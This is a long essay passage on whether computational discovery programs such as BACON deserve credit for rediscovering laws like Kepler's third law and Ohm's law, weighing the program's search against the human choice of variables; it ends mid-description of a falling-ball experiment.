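# Can discovery programs be credited with the representational choices of historical scientists?

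## What a discovery program is given and what it finds

A discovery program is software that takes data and returns a law, classification or model that its makers did not build in as the answer. Such programs have existed for about half a century. Many of their best-known results are rediscoveries, which the people who set up the program already knew. Programs have rediscovered the ideal gas law, Ohm's law of electrical resistance and Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun to the time it takes to complete an orbit. Philosophers, historians and computer scientists disagree about how much of the original achievement a program repeats in these cases, because people prepared the data.

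A table lists the weight and volume of three lumps of iron, one per row: 79 grams and 10 cubic centimetres, 158 and 20, 237 and 30. A program that tries simple combinations of the columns will soon divide weight by volume, get 7.9 in every row, and report a constant. The regularity is real and the program was not given the number, but someone had already decided that weight and volume matter, that colour, shape and price do not, and that the three lumps belong together because they are all iron. If the table had listed price instead of volume, or included a piece of cork, the program might have found nothing. When a program repeats a famous discovery, who should get the credit for such decisions: the program, the people who drew up its table, or the scientist who first described the phenomenon that way?

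A decision of this kind is a representational choice. It settles which things exist in a phenomenon, which quantities to measure and which cases belong together, before anyone looks for a law. Some of these choices reach the program as input variables, the quantities or labels that appear as columns in its data. Others reach it as ontological categories, the kinds of thing that a description assumes to exist, such as "gas", "element", "planet orbiting the Sun" or, in the table above, "iron". Both usually rest on an idealised model, a deliberately simplified picture of the phenomenon that fixes what matters and what one may ignore. Whoever drew up the table treated the lumps as solid, uniform and equally warm, although real iron expands when it is hot and real castings have bubbles in them.

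Herbert Simon, the psychologist and economist who did most to start this field, gave an example from his own career of how much earlier work a finished table can hide. If the words of a book are ranked by frequency, the nth most frequent word occurs about 1/n times as often as the most frequent one. About half of the different words occur exactly once, a sixth twice and a twelfth three times, which fits the formula 1/(i(i + 1)) for words that occur i times. In *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, Simon (1987) recalled finding that formula in 1954 in much the same way as his programs would. The formula is not hard to find once the fractions are listed in order, but somebody first had to think of counting words without regard to their meaning or order, and of sorting them by the count. Simon compared this to a recipe for rabbit stew that begins with catching the rabbit, and said that he had come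 across data of this sort only once in his life.

### The stages of a discovery

The work that leads from a phenomenon to a law falls roughly into seven stages, which people and a program can share. For example, Langley, Zytkow and colleagues (1984), in *The Search for Regularity*, described a run of BACON.6, a program that looks for numerical laws, on the behaviour of gases. They supplied three values each for the amount of gas N, its temperature T in degrees Celsius and its pressure P, and the program could read off the volume V for any combination. Its output amounts to PV = N(8.32T + 2271.4), the ideal gas law.

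| Stage | What it settles | Who does it in the gas run |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of thing | What exists in the phenomenon | People: there is a gas, and it comes in amounts |
| Quantities | What to measure | People: amount, temperature, pressure, volume |
| Instruments | How to get numbers | People: the readings arrive as numbers |
| Cases | Which observations to make, keep or clean | Both: people pick three values per quantity, the program forms all 27 combinations |
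| Forms of law | Which kinds of equation are admissible | People: the user supplies a list |
| Search | Which equation fits | Program |
| Interpretation | What the result means | People: they recognise the ideal gas law |

The search did find something that nobody had put in the table. Dividing 2271.4 by 8.32 gives 273, the number of degrees between absolute zero and zero on the Celsius scale. The program had no representation of absolute zero, and a reader needed some physics to recognize it in the output, but the number came from the search. An account of the credit has to include that as well as the five rows above "Search", where people did all or part of the work.

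Like most discovery programs, BACON.6 starts, for most purposes, at the search. In *Integrated Systems for Computational Scientific Discovery* (2024), Pat Langley, the computer scientist who wrote the first BACON programs, divides the general task into what a program is "given" and what it must "find". It is given data, knowledge about the domain and a space of candidate categories, laws or models, and must find the candidates that describe or explain the data. Everything it is given comes from earlier stages, and Langley acknowledges that existing systems rely on their developers to encode it. Programs that look for qualitative laws, such as that acids react with alkalis to form salts, assume a ready-made taxonomy of chemicals. Programs that look for equations often assume that someone has already established which substances react. Langley also reports that the field has not tackled the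 design of instruments from physical parts at all. The philosopher Donald Gillies made a similar complaint in 1996, repeated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, that a program cannot determine by itself which data are relevant, which data to relate to each other, or what form of law to look for.

That description fits BACON.6 but is too sweeping for the field. Langley's survey includes programs that build taxonomies, such as one from 1988 that sorted stars into classes by their infrared spectra. It also includes Adam, a robotic system from 2009 that devised and ran its own growth experiments on yeast, then revised its model of what the genes do. These programs start at an earlier stage of research than BACON.6, but people had still decided to record infrared spectra and to describe yeast in terms of genes. Because the starting point varies, one has to check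 it for each program before judging credit.

Deciding what the problem is comes before all seven stages, and Langley leaves it out of his list of components. Simon et al., in an article on discovery as problem solving, conceded that the target of an inquiry is often vague, and asked how anyone would have defined the "problem of combustion" just before Lavoisier, the French chemist who explained burning by oxygen. Battleday and Gershman (2024), in *Artificial intelligence for science*, call solving problems that scientists have specified in advance the "easy problem" of science, and coming up with the problem the "hard problem". They judged the hard problem to be beyond the discovery algorithms of the time, because it requires continually revising concepts under poorly defined constraints.

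### Three claims about a rediscovery

Writers on rediscovery often fail to distinguish three claims, any of which can be true while another is false: that the program finds the law, that it explains how the scientist found the law, and that it deserves the credit.

The easiest claim to check is that a program finds a law, because one can compare what went in with what came out. Even Albrecht Heeffer, a historian and philosopher of science at Ghent University and a severe critic of BACON, accepts in *Models of Scientific Discovery* that the program finds some laws in the data people give it. But finding is a matter of degree, and a program finds very little if the data and the list of forms leave only one candidate. Darden (1997), a philosopher who had built such systems herself, describes in *Recent Work in Computational Scientific Discovery* having to avoid both a design that trivially reproduces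 its target and one that cannot reach it.

The claim that a program explains a discovery needs historical evidence, which a successful run does not supply. Heeffer compares discovery programs to chess programs, which beat the world champion by searching up to twenty half-moves ahead. When the grandmaster Capablanca was asked how far ahead he looked, he said one move, the right one. A program can match a human result while showing almost nothing about how the human reached it. BACON's builders were sometimes careful about this. Langley and colleagues said in 1984 that they aimed only to develop methods sufficient for making such discoveries, not to explain historical details. Simon wrote that the programs offer a "possible explanation" of the scientists' success if they start from essentially the same conditions as the scientists did. Darden calls these "how possibly" accounts. Showing how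 a discovery did happen, rather than how it could have happened, requires notebooks, letters and the tables that the scientist actually had. KEKADA, a program that Deepak Kulkarni and Simon built to model the work of the biochemist Hans Krebs, drew on laboratory notebooks, so it has a better claim to be an explanation than a program that starts from a textbook table.

Whether a program deserves credit depends on what we think a discoverer has to do. Duede and Friedman discuss two cases in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*. In 1974 farmers digging a well in China found the first fragments of the Terracotta Army, and most people would not call that a scientific discovery by the farmers. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell Burnell, then a second-year doctoral student, noticed a recurring signal on the chart recorder of a radio telescope and could not say what it was, but most people credit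 her with discovering the pulsar. Apparently, finding something important is not enough for credit, and understanding it at the time is not always necessary. Duede and Friedman conclude that AI systems can be discoverers if they reveal or close a gap in knowledge, though this does not make a system a scientist or a candidate for prizes. Their opponents hold that a discoverer must be competent in the field, and they think AI systems are not.

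Whichever side is right, explaining how a discovery was made is different from deserving credit for it. A program might retrace Kepler's reasoning step by step and deserve no credit, because its author had copied the steps from Kepler. Another might deserve a good deal of credit for reaching a new law by a route no human would take. Credit for one stage also does not extend to the stages before it. Someone who thinks BACON.6 earned full credit for its search can still deny that it earned any for the choice of pressure and volume.

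### From Popper to language models

When this research began, most philosophers of science thought there was nothing for it to study. Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that the act of conceiving a theory neither needs logical analysis nor is open to it. He thought that how a new idea occurs to someone might interest psychologists, but that logic concerns only how the idea is then tested. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry traces this attitude to William Whewell, who wrote in 1840 that every discovery begins with a "happy thought" that no rule can produce.

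Simon replied in 1966 with a proposal to automate discovery. The philosopher Stephen Downes describes him as an early advocate of rational discovery against Popper. Simon held that discovery requires no special faculty and that scientists search through possibilities as chess players and diagnosing physicians do, using heuristics, which are rules of thumb that guide a search but can fail. This answers Popper only in part, because he had denied that there is a logic of discovery, and a heuristic is weaker than a logic. Darden quotes Bruce Buchanan, another founder of the field, as saying that researchers gave up looking for a method that yields true hypotheses and looked for methods that yield plausible ones.

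Buchanan helped build DENDRAL, an early success of the 1970s. It worked out the structure of organic molecules from their chemical formulas and their mass spectra, which record the masses of the fragments when a molecule breaks up. DENDRAL contained a great deal of chemistry, and its builders wanted a tool for a hard task of the day rather than a model of how chemists think. The BACON series, which began in the late 1970s, instead used little domain knowledge and focused on historical cases. Langley (1979) reported in *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* that a single program had reached versions of about six known results, including Galileo's work on the pendulum and on constant acceleration, Coulomb's law of electric force, and the three laws named at the start of this section. By 1984 the group also had programs for qualitative laws and for the composition of substances. Most of the debate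 about credit is still about these programs.

Later researchers still used search, but with different methods. Symbolic regression automatically searches mathematical expressions for one that fits a data set. In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson published Eureqa, which produces equations by a process modelled on natural selection, and by 2020 others were using neural networks to find equations that people can read.

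The newest systems build on language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text. In Google DeepMind's FunSearch, a language model writes short programs and a separate routine, which people supply, scores them. One of the discoveries that Duede and Friedman would attribute to AI is FunSearch's result on packing items into bins as they arrive. *Automated Scientific Discovery* (Kramer, Cerrato and Brugger, 2026) covers work from equation discovery to autonomous systems. Rediscovery is a poorer test of language models than it was of BACON, which had no physics books to draw on. A language model's training text very probably contains Kepler's third law many times, along with the variables that go into it.

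There are three main views about who deserves the credit. One credits the program. Bridewell (2010) states its central claim in *Two Kinds of Knowledge in Scientific Discovery*, writing that the field's most fundamental result was that programs "could actually make discoveries". Another credits the people who chose the variables, on the ground that the law was easy to find once the right columns of data were side by side. The third divides the credit. Langley (1998) gave an early statement of this view in *The Computer-Aided Discovery of Scientific Knowledge*, identifying five steps at which developers or users influence a discovery program and recommending that they continue to do so.

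## The case for crediting the program

Simon and Langley built BACON with the psychologist Gary Bradshaw and, later, the computer scientist Jan Zytkow. All four shared Simon's view that scientists search for laws the way people solve any other problem, by trying a possibility, seeing how far it falls short, and using the result to choose what to try next. If a program that only searches can get from Kepler's data to his third law, then searching is enough for that step. Most of the group's arguments are about this sufficiency claim. Crediting the program requires a further premise, that a discoverer earns credit for taking the step and not for having some special faculty while taking it. Anyone who accepts that premise will find it hard to credit Kepler for the step but not the program.

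Simon held that "insight" is just another word for recognition, the everyday process by which we see that something is familiar, and that we could define "creativity" and "genius" in equally ordinary terms or do without them. He and his colleagues made the case at length in their 1987 book *Scientific Discovery*. In his review, *Computerized Creativity*, Paul Thagard called the book exciting and praised what the computational approach had produced.

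BACON contains almost no knowledge of physics, and the group thought this counted in its favour as a model of a physicist. Simon, Langley and Bradshaw (1981), in *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving*, distinguish strong methods of solving problems from weak ones. Strong methods are tailored to a subject that people already understand well, so an expert can recognise the type of problem and calculate the answer. Weak methods, such as trying something and adjusting it, work in almost any subject because they need little knowledge of it. Nobody is an expert in new territory, so even a great scientist has to search by trial and error there, as a novice does. BACON's lack of physics also helps the case for crediting it, since a program with only a few general rules has fewer places where its designers could have hidden the answer.

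### Three rules and Kepler's third law

The first BACON program, which Langley described in *BACON* in 1977, worked in an artificial two-dimensional world of labelled objects. The programmer chose the attributes of the objects, such as position, colour and velocity, and the laws that governed them, and the program had to recover the laws. Langley listed as a limitation the special knowledge he had given the program, that time and objects are useful dimensions to generalise over. He thought a more general program would not need it.

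Later versions worked on tables of measurements and kept the same kind of rule. Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, give three:

- If the values of X rise as the values of Y rise, compute the ratio X/Y.
- If the values of X rise as the values of Y fall, compute the product XY.
- If the values of X are nearly constant, propose that X always has that value.

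The ratio rule divides one column by another when the two rise together, and the product rule multiplies them when one rises as the other falls. In both cases, some of the variation cancels out. The program then treats the new column like a measured one, so it can apply the rules again to its own results.

*The BACON system for equation discovery from scientific data* (Miller and Banerjee, 2025) reprints a small example with three invented planets, in which D is a planet's distance from its sun and P is the time it takes to complete an orbit.

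| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.333 | 3 | 1 |

D and P rise together, so the program computes D/P and gets 1, 0.5 and 0.333. These values fall as D rises, so it multiplies D/P by D to get D²/P, with the values 1, 2 and 3. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies the two and gets D³/P², which equals 1 for all three planets. The program then applies its rule for constants and proposes that D³/P² is always 1, which is Kepler's third law in the units of this table.

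The run also works with figures for real planets. Simon and colleagues used the distances and periods of the six planets from Mercury to Saturn, with distance in multiples of the Earth's distance from the Sun and periods in days. D²/P varied fivefold, from 0.0017 for Mercury to 0.0085 for Saturn, but D³/P² came to 7.50 millionths for every planet. (Whether Kepler went about it in this way is a separate question.)

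The table contains no cubes or squares, so the program found the exponents by searching, but the search was short. If we allow whole-number exponents for D and P whose absolute values add up to at most five, and count an expression and its reciprocal as one, there are thirty expressions to try. The program's rules let it compute only three of them, though a patient person could try all thirty in an afternoon. If BACON had found only this law, few people would have thought it worth arguing about.

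Real measurements never give a perfectly constant column, so someone has to decide how much variation to allow. In Langley and Zytkow's figures for a falling body, distance divided by the square of the time runs from 9.75 to 9.83, and the program accepts it as constant. Miller and Banerjee's version checks whether every value lies within a set percentage of the average. The values 0.80, 0.95 and 1.25 pass with a tolerance of 30 per cent but fail with one of 15 per cent. People set the starting tolerance, and if it is loose enough, a program will find a "law" in almost any table.

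### More variables, and useless ones

Most laws relate more than two quantities. From BACON.3 onwards, the program handles them in levels. It changes one quantity while holding the others fixed, finds a law, and then treats that law as a single observation at the next level up. In one run of BACON.4 on gases, Simon and colleagues started it with one unit of gas at 300 kelvin. It changed the pressure and found that pressure times volume was always 2,496. It repeated this at other temperatures and found that pressure times volume divided by temperature was always 8.32. It then changed the amount of gas and found the full ideal gas law, after reaching Boyle's law and Charles's law along the way.

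Changing one variable at a time also lets a program reject irrelevant columns. If someone adds the colour of the container to the gas table, the program can change the colour while holding everything else fixed. The volume stays the same, so the program can leave colour out of the law. Langley listed the ability to discover and ignore irrelevant variables among the features of BACON.3. This ability partly answers the complaint that people had already picked out the relevant quantities, because the program can do some of the picking.

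This is only a partial answer, because a program can discard a column in this way but cannot add one that people left out. The method also needs experiments. Nobody can change a planet's colour to see whether its year changes, and in a table of only six planets, irrelevant columns may rise and fall with the distance by chance. Langley and Zytkow report that they dropped the ability to discard columns from later versions to concentrate on other problems. BACON.4 could still record that colour made no difference, but it would test colour again in the next experiment. FAHRENHEIT, a successor that Zytkow designed, marks such a variable as irrelevant and skips it from then on.

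People also chose the order in which BACON changed the variables, and that order could determine whether a run succeeded. Black's law, for example, gives the final temperature of a mixture of two liquids. If one container holds one unit of water at 20 degrees and another holds M units at 40 degrees, the final temperature is 20(1 + 2M)/(1 + M). BACON's rules cannot find that formula, so a run that starts by changing M gets stuck, but a run that starts with the temperatures finds a straight line and can go on to the amounts. The published runs on Black's law always changed the temperatures first. FAHRENHEIT does better here too, because it can choose the order itself. When it finds no pattern for one variable, it moves that variable to the back of the queue and tries another.

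### Ohm's law from labels

The charge that people supplied the variables is weaker against BACON.4, because it can introduce variables of its own. It does this with intrinsic properties, which are numbers it assigns to labelled objects, such as wires or substances, to account for differences between them. *Data-Driven and Expectation-Driven Discovery of Empirical Laws* (Langley, Bradshaw and Simon, 1982) works through the example of Ohm's law using the next version, BACON.5, which has the same ability.

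By Ohm's law, the current in a circuit equals the voltage of the battery divided by the resistance of the wire. The program's data contain neither voltage nor resistance. They consist of three batteries labelled A, B and C, three wires labelled X, Y and Z, and the current for each of the nine combinations. Here are the nine currents, with the numbers that the program works out from them:

| Wire | Current with A | Number stored for the wire | Current with B | Current with B ÷ stored number | Current with C | Current with C ÷ stored number |
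|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3.4763 | 3.4763 | 3.9781 | 1.1444 | 5.5629 | 1.6003 |
| Y | 4.8763 | 4.8763 | 5.5803 | 1.1444 | 7.8034 | 1.6003 |
| Z | 3.0590 | 3.0590 | 3.5007 | 1.1444 | 4.8952 | 1.6003 |

The program begins with battery A and tries each wire in turn. The current changes from wire to wire, but X, Y and Z are only names, and the program cannot divide a current by a name. So it gives each wire a number equal to its current: 3.4763 for X, 4.8763 for Y and 3.0590 for Z. Dividing each current by this number gives exactly 1 for every wire. Because the program copied the numbers from the currents, the result would be 1 whatever the currents were.

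The empirical content comes from battery B. The program divides the new currents by the numbers it stored for the wires and gets 1.1444 for all three. The ratios could have differed, for example if battery B had sent more current than A through wire X but less through wire Y. The stored numbers would then have been useless outside the experiment they came from. The ratios agree because of a fact about circuits, that the currents through the wires keep the same proportions to one another whichever battery is used. Battery C gives another constant ratio, 1.6003.

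The program now has a ratio for each battery (1, 1.1444 and 1.6003). The batteries are also identified only by name, so it assigns them these ratios as a second intrinsic property. A physicist would call the battery's number its voltage and the wire's number its conductance (the reciprocal of resistance), with battery A's voltage as the unit. The current is the product of the two, which is Ohm's law in a slightly unusual form.

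The program describes nine currents with five numbers, three for the wires and two for batteries B and C, since battery A counts as 1 by convention. Five of the currents are needed to define these numbers. The other four count as discovery, because the program could have predicted them in advance. After measuring the current with battery B and wire X, for example, it could have multiplied its stored numbers for wires Y and Z by 1.1444 to predict currents of 5.580 and 3.501, both correct to three decimal places. The share of currents it could predict grows with the number of objects. For a hundred batteries and a hundred wires, 199 numbers would describe ten thousand currents.

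The agreement in the table is perfect because Langley and colleagues calculated the currents instead of measuring them. They made up the voltages and resistances, and assumed that Ohm's law holds and that the batteries have no internal resistance. The example shows that the method can recover hidden quantities from labels and clean readings. It is weaker evidence about what the program would have done with Ohm's readings.

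Some properties depend on more than one object. Friction depends on both surfaces in contact, so a number stored for rubber on glass may not apply to rubber on ice. BACON.5 therefore compares the values from one experiment with those from the next, and carries a number over only if the two sets are linearly related. Otherwise, it keeps the number tied to the conditions in which it arose.

The same mechanism produced many textbook quantities. Simon and colleagues list inertial mass, specific heat, density and the refractive index among the properties that BACON.4 introduced. The program derived inertial mass from data on pairs of blocks joined by a spring. When the spring is stretched and released, the two blocks accelerate at different rates, in a ratio that is fixed for each pair. The ratio was 1.20 for blocks A and B and 0.80 for A and C. If each block has its own mass, the ratio for B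 and C should be 0.80/1.20, or 0.667, which matches the data.

In chemistry, BACON.4 also looks for common divisors. In one set of data, the weight of oxygen in a standard volume of gas is 0.715 for nitrous oxide, 1.430 for sulphur dioxide and 1.430 for carbon dioxide. All three are multiples of 0.715, and the program reports the multiples 1, 2 and 2, which are the numbers of oxygen atoms in the three molecules (N₂O, SO₂ and CO₂). Yet Simon and colleagues denied that BACON.4 had discovered the atomic theory. They found it hard to specify exactly what was missing, but suggested that a program with an atomic theory would need some internal representation of atoms and of how they rearrange in a reaction, whereas BACON.4 had only the numbers.

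So the charge that people supplied the variables is only partly right. In the Ohm run, people supplied one measured quantity, the current, and the program added two more. But people also supplied the objects, by telling the program that a circuit consists of a battery and a wire, and that wire X in one experiment is the same as wire X in the next. In the run with the blocks, they also told it that the two positions in a pair are interchangeable, so that a mass found for a block in one position would apply in the other. In terms of the seven stages of discovery, BACON.4 takes over part of the choice of quantities but none of the choice of what kinds of thing there are.

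### Whether the rules contain the answers

A critic can grant all this and still suspect that BACON's programmers, who knew the laws, wrote rules that would lead to them. Simon and colleagues admitted that BACON had discovered nothing new to science, and that until such a program did, people could say its programmers had implicitly given it the knowledge it needed. They knew of no formal test for this. The only check was to read the program and look for assumptions that served no purpose except to produce a particular result, and they judged that there were few.

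The best evidence for crediting the program is the range of laws it found with a short list of rules. BACON.4 has four kinds of rule, which deal with pairs of quantities that change together, moving up a level, intrinsic properties and common divisors. None of them refers to planets, gases or circuits. Bradshaw, Langley and Simon (1983) report in *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation* that they developed the early versions mainly on Kepler's third law, Ohm's law and the law of refraction, without Black's law in mind. When they later supplied data of the kind that Black had, the program found his law. Black's law is therefore a much better test than the laws used in the design, though the researchers still chose it and prepared the data knowing what the answer should be.

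BACON.5 relies more on expectations about what a law will look like. If two objects in an experiment have the same set of properties, it assumes that the law has the same form for both, so it has to work out the formula for only one of them. Langley et al. (1981) report in *BACON.5* that this and similar shortcuts helped it find Black's law, the conservation of momentum and Joule's formulation of the conservation of energy. The assumption is a good one because many laws of physics are symmetrical in this way, but it is knowledge about physics that people put into the program. Bradshaw and colleagues state that the program can find Black's law without this assumption, but that it has to search more.

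Schaffer (1990), in *A Proven Domain-Independent Scientific Function-Finding Algorithm*, complained that the evidence for BACON and its relatives was anecdotal. It consisted of reports that a program had found the desired answer in one or more hand-picked, often artificial cases, so it did not show how often the rules would fail on laws that nobody had picked. This is a fair criticism of the evidence for the program's reliability. It weakens the sufficiency claim less, because that claim requires only that the rules are enough in the cases where they succeed.

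### Scientists inherit their data too

The group's other reply to the charge is that human scientists rarely choose all their own variables either. Black, for example, worked out his law in about 1760 from figures in a standard chemistry textbook by Herman Boerhaave. The figures came from an experiment that Daniel Fahrenheit, the inventor of the mercury thermometer, had carried out at Boerhaave's request. Bradshaw and colleagues estimate that they were 25 to 35 years old when Black used them.

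Those who had the figures before Black could not make sense of them. They commonly held that the final temperature of a mixture depends on how much of each substance goes in and not on what the substances are. But mercury, although much heavier than water, changed the temperature of a mixture less than an equal volume of water did. Black gave each substance its own number, its specific heat, and used it to calculate the average. BACON does the same when it assigns an intrinsic property to the labels "water" and "mercury". We credit Black with the law although Fahrenheit took the measurements and Boerhaave published them, so it is inconsistent to deny the program credit because it also worked from inherited data.

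Simon made the general argument that discovery is incremental, so an explanation of any one discovery should take everything that came before it as its starting conditions and explain only the next step. On this view, it is no objection to BACON that the idea of measuring temperature came from someone else, because Black also got that idea from others.

The reply works against the view that a discoverer must start from nothing. But Black got his data from Boerhaave, who did not know Black's law and so could not have arranged his figures to bring it out. The people who prepared BACON's tables did know the law, and they could hardly avoid using that knowledge when they chose which columns to include. Black also had to set aside a common opinion about what the figures meant, whereas BACON did not.

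Giving people the same table that the program gets makes the comparison fairer. Qin and Simon did this in *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990). They asked fourteen people to find a law that summarised two columns of numbers, and tape-recorded them as they worked. The columns listed the planets' distances from the Sun and their orbital periods, but had no meaningful labels, and the participants did not know where the data came from. Four of the fourteen found Kepler's third law, and a fifth came very close.

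The participants did not know that the numbers were about planets, so they could not use any astronomy. Four of them still found the law, which is good evidence that a search through formulas is enough to get to it from these two columns. Their success also fits an earlier study by Gerwin, which Langley and Zytkow describe as a forerunner of BACON. In 1974 Gerwin gave people ten pairs of numbers at a time, with some random error added, and asked for the function behind them. They looked for a pattern, proposed a function that would produce it, and looked for a further pattern in what the function left unexplained. Gerwin wrote a program that worked the same way.

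Nine of the fourteen participants did not come close to finding the law, so the search is not trivial for people, though the sample is small. A critic of BACON could still argue that if more than a quarter of the participants found the law once they were given the right two columns, the harder part of Kepler's achievement was perhaps arriving at those columns.

### BACON against a modern program

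If the choice of columns were all that mattered, any reasonable program given those columns should find the law. Miller and Banerjee tested this, although their purpose was to see whether old methods still have something to offer. They rebuilt BACON in a modern programming language, improved its handling of random error, and called the result BACON.7. They then compared it with PySR, a current symbolic regression program.

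For the ideal gas law, Miller and Banerjee took three values each of pressure, temperature and amount of gas, calculated the 27 volumes, and added random error to them. PySR's equations fitted the altered volumes more closely, but BACON.7's were about ten times as accurate on the true volumes, which neither program had seen. They suggest that PySR was fitting the errors along with the law, while BACON.7 averages its results over different parts of the table, so some of the errors cancel out. On a version of Ohm's law, again with 27 data points, BACON.7 found the correct form of the equation even with error in the data, while PySR found it only when there was none.

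Their third comparison is much less convincing. It concerns the birthday problem, which is to find how many people, on average, must enter a room one at a time before two of them share a birthday. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan found a formula that gives the answer for a year of any length. Miller and Banerjee ran a reconstruction of BACON.6 on the problem, with data for years of two to nine days, and its average squared error was some 7,000 times smaller than PySR's. But they had told BACON.6 the form of the answer, so it had to find only the coefficients, whereas PySR had to find the form as well.

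They also count a run of BACON as a success if any of the settings they tried leads to the right equation, and a run of PySR as a success if the right equation appears anywhere in its list of candidates. This standard is reasonable for a rediscovery, where the right equation is already known, but a scientist looking for an unknown law would not know which setting to trust. BACON.7 makes this worse because, when it finds no relation, it loosens its tolerances and tries again until it finds one, so it returns an equation whether or not there is a law to find.

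In the tests on the gas law and Ohm's law, BACON.7 and PySR had the same columns and the same 27 rows, but their results differed. The choice of columns cannot explain that difference, so some of the credit must go to the way the programs search. Part of BACON.7's advantage probably comes from its preference for products, ratios and straight lines, which suits laws of this kind, though people gave it that preference. PySR did better on Black's law, and Miller and Banerjee recommend it over their own BACON.7 for larger and noisier data sets.

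## The case for crediting the people who chose the variables

BACON.7 and PySR searched in different ways, but both started with columns that people had chosen. Critics of discovery programs think that most of the discovery was over by the time those columns existed. Their argument has five premises:

1. A program's search succeeds only if it has suitable variables and categories to work with.
2. People supplied those variables and categories.
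3. They could pick them only because they already had an idealised model of the phenomenon.
4. Arriving at that model was the hard part of the discovery.
5. Whoever skips the hard part of a discovery has not made it.

If all five premises are true, the program did not make the discovery. Critics rarely state the fifth, but the other four have no bearing on credit without it.

The first three premises are empirical. We can test the first by giving a program different columns, the second by reading its input, and the third by finding out how people came to choose the columns. The fifth is a rule for giving credit, and no experiment could confirm it. The fourth is partly empirical and partly a value judgement, because a "hard" step may be one that took a long time, which historians can investigate, or one that deserves more admiration than the rest. A step can take a long time without deserving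 more admiration. Tycho Brahe spent decades measuring the positions of the planets, but we credit the laws of their motion to Kepler, who used his measurements.

### What a search finds depends on its columns

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave a general reason to accept the first premise in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He invented the word "grue" for things that are either green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined by then. If the date is still in the future, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The same observations therefore fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", although the two disagree about emeralds not examined by that date. Which regularities we find depends on which predicates, or words for properties, we start with.

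Something similar can happen with an ordinary table. Suppose the lumps of iron from the first example, which weigh 79, 158 and 237 grams, are cubes, and someone records their surface areas instead of their volumes: 27.8, 44.2 and 57.9 square centimetres. BACON's rules lead from weight W and area A to W/A, then to W/A², and then to W²/A³, which is 0.289 for all three cubes. That value is the same for iron cubes of any size, but an iron ball of 10 cubic centimetres gives 0.55. Weight divided by volume is 7.9 for both the cubes and the ball. The three cubes fit both regularities equally well, so a program that had only these rows could not determine which would hold for other shapes.

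The first premise therefore needs a small correction. A search with unsuitable columns may well find a regularity, but that regularity is less likely to hold outside the table.

Khalili and Bouchachia (2021) write in *Toward Building Science Discovery Machines* that BACON's success, like that of two programs that looked for mathematical concepts, depended largely on a specific and optimal encoding of knowledge. They do not test this claim, and one of the two references they cite for it is a theory of "high-level perception" by some of BACON's best-known critics.

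### Perception, new concepts and the "right" variables

High-level perception is the process of making sense of complex data at an abstract, conceptual level. In *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) argue that much of traditional AI ignores this process, because programs start from representations that people have coded by hand. BACON, one of their main examples, receives a planet's distance from the Sun and its period as two numbers, so the programmers have already done the perceiving. They think this produces a distorted model of human thought.

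A defender of BACON could call this a division of labour and expect another program to supply the representations one day. Chalmers and colleagues reject this defence. They hold that perception cannot be separated from the rest of cognition even in principle, so no "representation module" could supply representations ready-made. If they are right, BACON does not model even one self-contained part of what a scientist does. Their claim is probably too strong, because other people had done some of the perceiving for Black, who took his figures from a textbook. But Black also changed his mind about what the figures measured, and BACON cannot do that.

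The philosopher Carl Hempel had a different worry, about the new concepts that theories need. He gave the general argument in his textbook *Philosophy of Natural Science* (1966) and applied it to machines in *Thoughts on the Limitations of Discovery by Computer* (1985). Atomic theories use terms such as "electron", but one can describe the evidence for them, such as spectra and cloud chamber tracks, without mentioning electrons. A procedure that only recombines the terms in the data will therefore never arrive at such a theory. Hempel accepted that a mechanical procedure could fit a curve to the length of a copper rod at various temperatures. But the curve contains no new concept, and whoever paired each length with a temperature already had the idea that one depends on the other.

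BACON.4's intrinsic properties are a partial counterexample to Hempel's objection, since neither voltage nor resistance appeared in its data on circuits. Alai (2004), in *A.I., Scientific Discovery and Realism*, replies that this is hardly theorising, because the program identifies the new property only by the effect it is supposed to explain, like saying that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". This is a little unfair, because the program's numbers for the wires were good enough to predict further currents. But the program had no account of what the numbers stood for. Hempel's objection seems right about electrons but too strong for quantities like resistance.

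Vulpiani and Baldovin (2019), in *Effective Equations in complex systems*, make the complaint as working physicists. Kepler, unlike BACON, did not start with distances and periods. His raw material was a list of the planets' positions in the sky, as seen from the Earth at different times. He chose the "right" variables, they write, because he believed in mathematical harmonies and in the theory of Copernicus, which was still controversial. (Heeffer has examined this case, and the law of refraction, in more historical detail.)

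They also describe research in which nobody knew the right variables in advance. A blade hangs in a shaking container of small beads, which knock it around its axis. With 350 beads, which fill about 5 per cent of the space, an equation for the blade's speed of rotation alone describes the motion well. With 2,600 beads, no such equation is adequate. The researchers had to add a second variable, a smoothed version of the blade's angle that follows its slow drift and leaves out the rattling. They chose the amount of smoothing by looking at the spectrum of the motion, and the new equations reproduced its main features.

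Vulpiani and Baldovin know of no general method for finding such variables, and conclude that only intuition or a preliminary understanding of the phenomenon can suggest them. Their example doesn't justify "only", since a program could also try smoothing a column. In a related simulation, they showed mathematically that no equation of the kind they wanted would work with a single variable. A calculation can therefore show that a variable is missing, although it may not show which one.

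### Falling balls and constant acceleration

None of these critics ran a discovery program on data that people had not first tidied up. In *Discovery of Physics from Data*, de Silva, Higdon and colleagues (2019) ran one on untidied measurements of falling bodies. Under the law associated with Galileo, all bodies fall with the same constant acceleration, about 9.8 metres per second squared near the ground, if we ignore air resistance. They asked whether an algorithm would find this law in measurements affected by air resistance.

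In June 2013 experimenters dropped eleven balls, twice each, from the Alex Fraser Bridge in Vancouver, about 35 metres above the landing site. They used two basketballs, a golf ball, a baseball, a tennis ball, a volleyball, a bowling ball and four whiffle balls, which are hollow with holes in them. Someone filmed the drops on a hand-held iPad at 15 frames per second, and the researchers estimated the balls' heights by tracking them in the video. They left out the bowling ball because the data from its first drop were corrupt.

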